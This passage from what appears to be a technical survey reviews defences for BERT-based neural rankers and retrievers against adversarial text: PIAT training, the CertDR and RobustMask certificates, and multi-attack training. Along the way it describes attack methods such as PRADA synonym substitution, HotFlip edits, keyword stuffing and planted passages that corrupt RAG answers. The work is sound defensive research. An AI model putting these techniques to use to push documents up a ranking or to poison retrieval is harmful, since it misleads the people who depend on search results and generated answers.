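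$$\mathcal{R}_{rob}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f)$$

Further training can make a ranker more accurate without making it more robust to attack. Suppose a model misranks 30 of 100 documents, and an attacker can lift 20 of the other 70. The natural error is 0.30, the boundary error is 0.20, and the robust error is their sum, 0.50. If further training corrects ten of the wrong ranks but an attacker can lift all ten of those documents, the natural error falls to 0.20, the boundary error rises to 0.30, and the robust error stays at 0.50.

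Calculating the boundary error requires the true ranks, which are unknown for most documents. Liu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that doesn't need them:

$$\mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f) \leq \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\max_{d' \in B_\epsilon(d)} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_f(q,d) \neq \pi_f(q,d')\}\right]$$

Here $B_\epsilon(d)$ is the word-substitution set, and the indicator is 1 if the edited document has a different rank from the original. The bound counts every document that a substitution can move, whether or not its original rank was correct. If the attacker in the first example can also move exactly 15 of the misranked documents, the bound is 0.35, while the true boundary error is 0.20.

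This leads to the training loss of their method, PIAT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{nat} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

The natural loss trains the model to score a relevant document above irrelevant ones. The adversarial loss compares the model's ranking of the clean candidates with its ranking after an attack on some of them. This comparison needs no labels, so PIAT can train on any document. But it doesn't measure whether either ranking is good, so the natural loss is needed to keep the ranker from collapsing as the image models did.

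Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the adversarial loss. One of them, ListMLE, uses the attacked scores to calculate the probability of the clean order. Suppose documents A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and an attack raises C to 2.5. The probability of the order A, B, C is then

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}+e^{2.5}} \times \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{2.5}} \approx 0.51 \times 0.38 \approx 0.19,$$

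compared with 0.49 before the attack. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which rises from 0.72 to 1.65. Another version, ListNet, also works with the probability of the whole order. The third compares the share of the total score that each document receives before and after the attack (the KL divergence). Liu and colleagues warn that it may penalise an attack too lightly when one document jumps from last place to first and the rest keep their order.

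They trained on 100,000 queries, a tenth of the training set, because creating the adversarial examples takes so long. For each query, they attacked ten candidate passages with PRADA's method, replacing up to 20 words in each. They set λ to 0.5. For testing, they attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 queries. The table shows the results for a BERT ranker. MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, with 0 if none is in the top ten. The attack success rate counts any rise in rank as a success.

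| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

The attack succeeds on 92% of passages when the model has standard training, but it lowers MRR by only 16% because many of those passages rise in the ranking without overtaking the relevant one. PIAT with ListNet reduces the drop in MRR to about 4%.

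PIAT improves both clean accuracy and robustness, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. Liu and colleagues credit the unlabelled documents, which standard training doesn't use, so part of the gain in clean accuracy may come from the extra training material. PIAT still has a trade-off between the two. When they varied λ from 0.2 to 0.8, high values slightly raised clean accuracy but made the model much less robust, and low values did the reverse.

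The 36.1% attack success rate is for the same kind of attack that PIAT used in training. Liu and colleagues leave other and unseen attacks to future work.

### A guarantee for the top K

A model that resists PRADA may still fail against a better search for synonyms. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that covers every permitted edit. They call a ranker certified top-K robust for a query if no substitution can lift a document from below rank K into the top K:

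$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d') > K \quad \text{for every } d \text{ ranked below } K \text{ and every } d' \in B_\epsilon(d)$$

An attacker may still move a document from rank 90 to rank 11 when K is 10. This is a success under PRADA's criterion but doesn't violate the guarantee.

Their method, CertDR, sets ε to 1, so the attacker may replace every word that has a synonym. If each of 100 words has ten synonyms, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions, far too many to check. CertDR avoids this by changing the ranker, using a technique called randomised smoothing:

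1. For each word, list its nearest synonyms.
2. Make many random versions of the document by replacing each word with a random choice from its list.
3. Score every version with the original ranker.
4. Average the scores, and rank the documents by these averages.

An attacker who replaces a word with a synonym has less influence on the average than on a single score, because the two words' lists largely overlap. If "doctor" and "physician" each have a list of 100 words and share 98 of them, a random choice from either list is usually a word that the other could also have supplied. The overlap $o_w$ is the smallest share that a word's list has in common with the list of any permitted synonym, here 0.98. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can raise a document's average score by at most

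$$o_d = 1 - \prod_{w} o_w,$$

where the product runs over the words that the attacker may replace. With 20 such words and an overlap of 0.98 for each, the limit is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and don't affect it.

CertDR certifies a query if the gap between the documents at ranks K and K + 1 is larger than the biggest possible rise:

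$$\bar{f}(q,d_K) - \bar{f}(q,d_{K+1}) > \max_{d \text{ below } K} o_d$$

If the tenth document scores 0.80, the eleventh scores 0.45 and the largest $o_d$ is 0.33, no substitution can bring a lower document into the top ten. This remains true if several authors edit their pages at once, since none of them can reach 0.80. If the gap between the tenth and eleventh scores is only 0.30, CertDR gives no guarantee, although there may be no successful attack. The test is stricter than necessary because the largest $o_d$ may belong to a document at rank 95 that cannot reach the top ten.

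### What the certificate assumes and costs

The certificate holds only if the attacker takes synonyms from the defender's own table. It doesn't cover synonyms missing from the table, inserted words or altered queries. It also applies only to reranking a fixed list of 100 candidates, so it doesn't cover a document from outside the list that gets past the retriever. The guarantee is statistical, because CertDR estimates each average from 1,000 random versions and accepts up to a 5% chance of a wrong certificate.

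Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries from each of two collections. The table shows the percentage that they could certify with a BERT ranker.

| K | Long documents | Short passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

For most queries, the method can't rule out that an edited document takes first place. Unexpectedly, it certifies twice as many passage queries for the top five as for the top four, because each top-K certificate depends only on the gap between the scores ranked K and K+1. If the fourth and fifth passages have nearly equal scores and the sixth is far behind, an attacker might lift the fifth into the top four but can't bring anything new into the top five.

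Smoothing lowers accuracy because the ranker scores randomly altered copies of each document. MRR@10 on the long documents fell from 0.443 to 0.226. Training the ranker on similarly altered documents raised it to 0.364, still 18% below the original.

CertDR also appears to reduce the success rate of actual PRADA attacks, from 96.7% to 40.0% on documents and from 91.4% to 57.4% on passages. But the lower figures cover only certified queries, while the undefended figures cover all 200. Wu and colleagues used K = 10 for documents and K = 5 for passages, so the certified shares in the table correspond to about 6 and 30 queries. Certified queries have unusually large gaps between neighbouring documents, which may make them harder to attack even without the defence.

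### RobustMask

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *RobustMask* that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their certificate allows any replacement word but limits the number of words the attacker may change. RobustMask hides a random part of the text, scores the rest, and averages the scores over many repetitions. Whenever the hidden part includes every changed word, the ranker receives the same input for the original and the edited document.

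For a text of *T* words with *k* left visible, the probability that at least one of *R* changed words stays visible is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}.$$

If each copy of a ten-word text shows three words, a single changed word is visible in 30% of the copies, and at least one of three changed words is visible in 71%. Hiding 90% of the text instead leaves one visible word and lowers these figures to 10% and 30%, but gives the ranker much less text to score.

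An edit can raise the average score by at most Δ times β, where β is the average score of the edited text when at least one changed word is visible. The published formula also multiplies this by α, which is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose the visible words. The derivation doesn't seem to justify this factor. Suppose only one word out of ten is visible to a ranker, and the score is 1 if that word is the attacker's and 0 otherwise. Replacing one word raises the average from 0 to 0.1, which equals Δβ. With α = 1/10, the published formula would put the maximum rise at only 0.01.

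For a 58-word passage with six words visible, α is about one in 40 million. With α this small, the published test would certify almost any list against almost any change. The reported rates are much lower than this test would produce, so the experiments may have used a different one.

Another problem is that RobustMask estimates β from random positions in the existing text, while an attacker would choose the words that raise the score most. A strict guarantee has to allow for β = 1, as an earlier method for images did. In the 58-word passage, changing 17 words (29%) gives Δ = 0.89, so the tenth document would need a lead of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few neighbouring documents are likely to be that far apart.

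Liu, Chen and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. They also report that it certifies 58% of queries for the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. But the 9.5% matches the original CertDR result, which allowed synonyms for every word and used a different test setup. Hiding more words certified fewer queries but allowed larger changes, so the share of certified queries should be read alongside the number of words the attacker may change.

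RobustMask reduces accuracy much less than CertDR does. On MS MARCO, RobustMask lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 34.1 with 60% of words hidden, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. BERT's pretraining on predicting hidden words probably helps RobustMask.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also ran four actual attacks. Query+ is keyword stuffing, while Collision and PAT put an optimised phrase at the start of the document. The table shows attack success rates for the top ten, in percent, so lower values are better for the defender. (The published caption calls them defence success rates, but the discussion treats them as attack success rates.)

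| Ranker | Query+ | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| Trained on shifted embeddings (PGD) | 73.8 | 75.6 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Trained on PAT examples | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

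These results don't depend on the disputed formula, and they favour RobustMask, especially at high masking rates. The attacks changed no more than 5% of the text. When an attack added a phrase, Liu, Chen and colleagues cut the same length from the end of the document and treated the edit as a replacement. But a phrase inserted at the start still shifts all the remaining words. The certificate compares texts position by position, so almost the whole document would count as changed.

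### New documents have no neighbourhood

Both certificates cover versions near a document already in the list. A planted document has no original, so neither certificate applies to it. In the CertDR example, the certificate shows that no edited document from below rank ten can reach 0.80. An attacker who writes a new page that scores 0.85 still enters the top ten, and this doesn't contradict the proof.

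The guarantee covers some copies, because a ranker of this kind scores the text and not its author. If the attacker copies the page at rank 40 and replaces words with listed synonyms, the copy can't enter the top ten either. But an attacker would do better to copy the page at rank 1 and insert a false claim, much as MIRAGE rewrites a genuine document. The certificate doesn't limit versions of pages already in the top K.

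A budget on the number of planted documents gives a different guarantee without any training. If a single-stage ranker scores each document independently, at least seven of the original top ten stay in the top ten after an attacker plants three documents. This guarantee offers little protection in RAG, where one false document may be enough to corrupt the generated answer.

A useful certificate against planted documents would have to show that no irrelevant or false text can outscore relevant documents. That requires a definition of relevance that applies to every possible text, while a synonym table only has to list interchangeable words. For now, defenders have to test resistance to planted documents by experiment.

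### Does training on one attack help against another?

In the RobustMask experiments, training on PAT examples lowered PRADA's success rate from 78.6% to 31.0%, although the two attacks alter documents in different ways. PAT's own success rate fell only from 29.3% to 26.8%. The rates are consistent with a test of about 41 cases, in which that drop would be a single case. Training on shifted embeddings also lowered PRADA's success rate but raised Collision's from 51.2% to 75.6%.

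Tamber and colleagues studied the question more systematically. They trained a dense retriever and a reranker against several kinds of attack, one at a time and then together. For character edits, word edits and HotFlip swaps, they altered each training text in one step and penalised any rise in its score:

$$w \left[ s(q,d') - s(q,d) \right]_+^2$$

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.04*w* to the loss, and a fall adds nothing. They also trained on passages with inserted text and on embeddings shifted by one PGD step. They knew of no earlier work that trained retrievers or rerankers against HotFlip-style attacks, which are used to generate many planted passages.

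In the tests, an attacker has up to 512 steps to edit an irrelevant passage so that it ranks first for a query. The table gives the average number of steps needed, counting failures as 512. "Simple edits" are changes such as swapped letters and repeated words. The "sentence" columns show how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score.

| Trained against | Retriever: simple edits | HotFlip | Sentence | Reranker: simple edits | HotFlip | Sentence |
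|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 16 | 31.2% | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 161 | 20 | 29.5% | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 66 | 18 | 30.2% | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings | 80 | 17 | 28.2% | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 64 | 16 | 10.2% | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 163 | 24 | 10.4% | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training a model against one attack that alters existing words also helps protect it against other attacks of that kind. On the retriever, training on simple edits worked slightly better against HotFlip than training on HotFlip itself. This robustness carries over poorly to inserted text. On the reranker, training on inserted text nearly eliminated successful sentence insertions but made the model somewhat easier to attack with word edits.

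Combining all four kinds of training gave the broadest protection, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. PIAT also improved robustness without reducing accuracy, unlike most of the image defences.

These gains depend on the attack budget. Within 512 steps, every HotFlip attack succeeded against every version of the retriever, including the one with combined training. With a limit of 20 steps, the defence would have looked much stronger, since the average attack needed 16 steps without it and 24 with it. Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets make models look more robust than they are.

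The extra steps may matter to an attacker who edits an existing page and wants to keep most of its text, but they hardly matter to one who plants new passages. Zhong and colleagues, for example, ran 5,000 HotFlip steps on each passage they planted.
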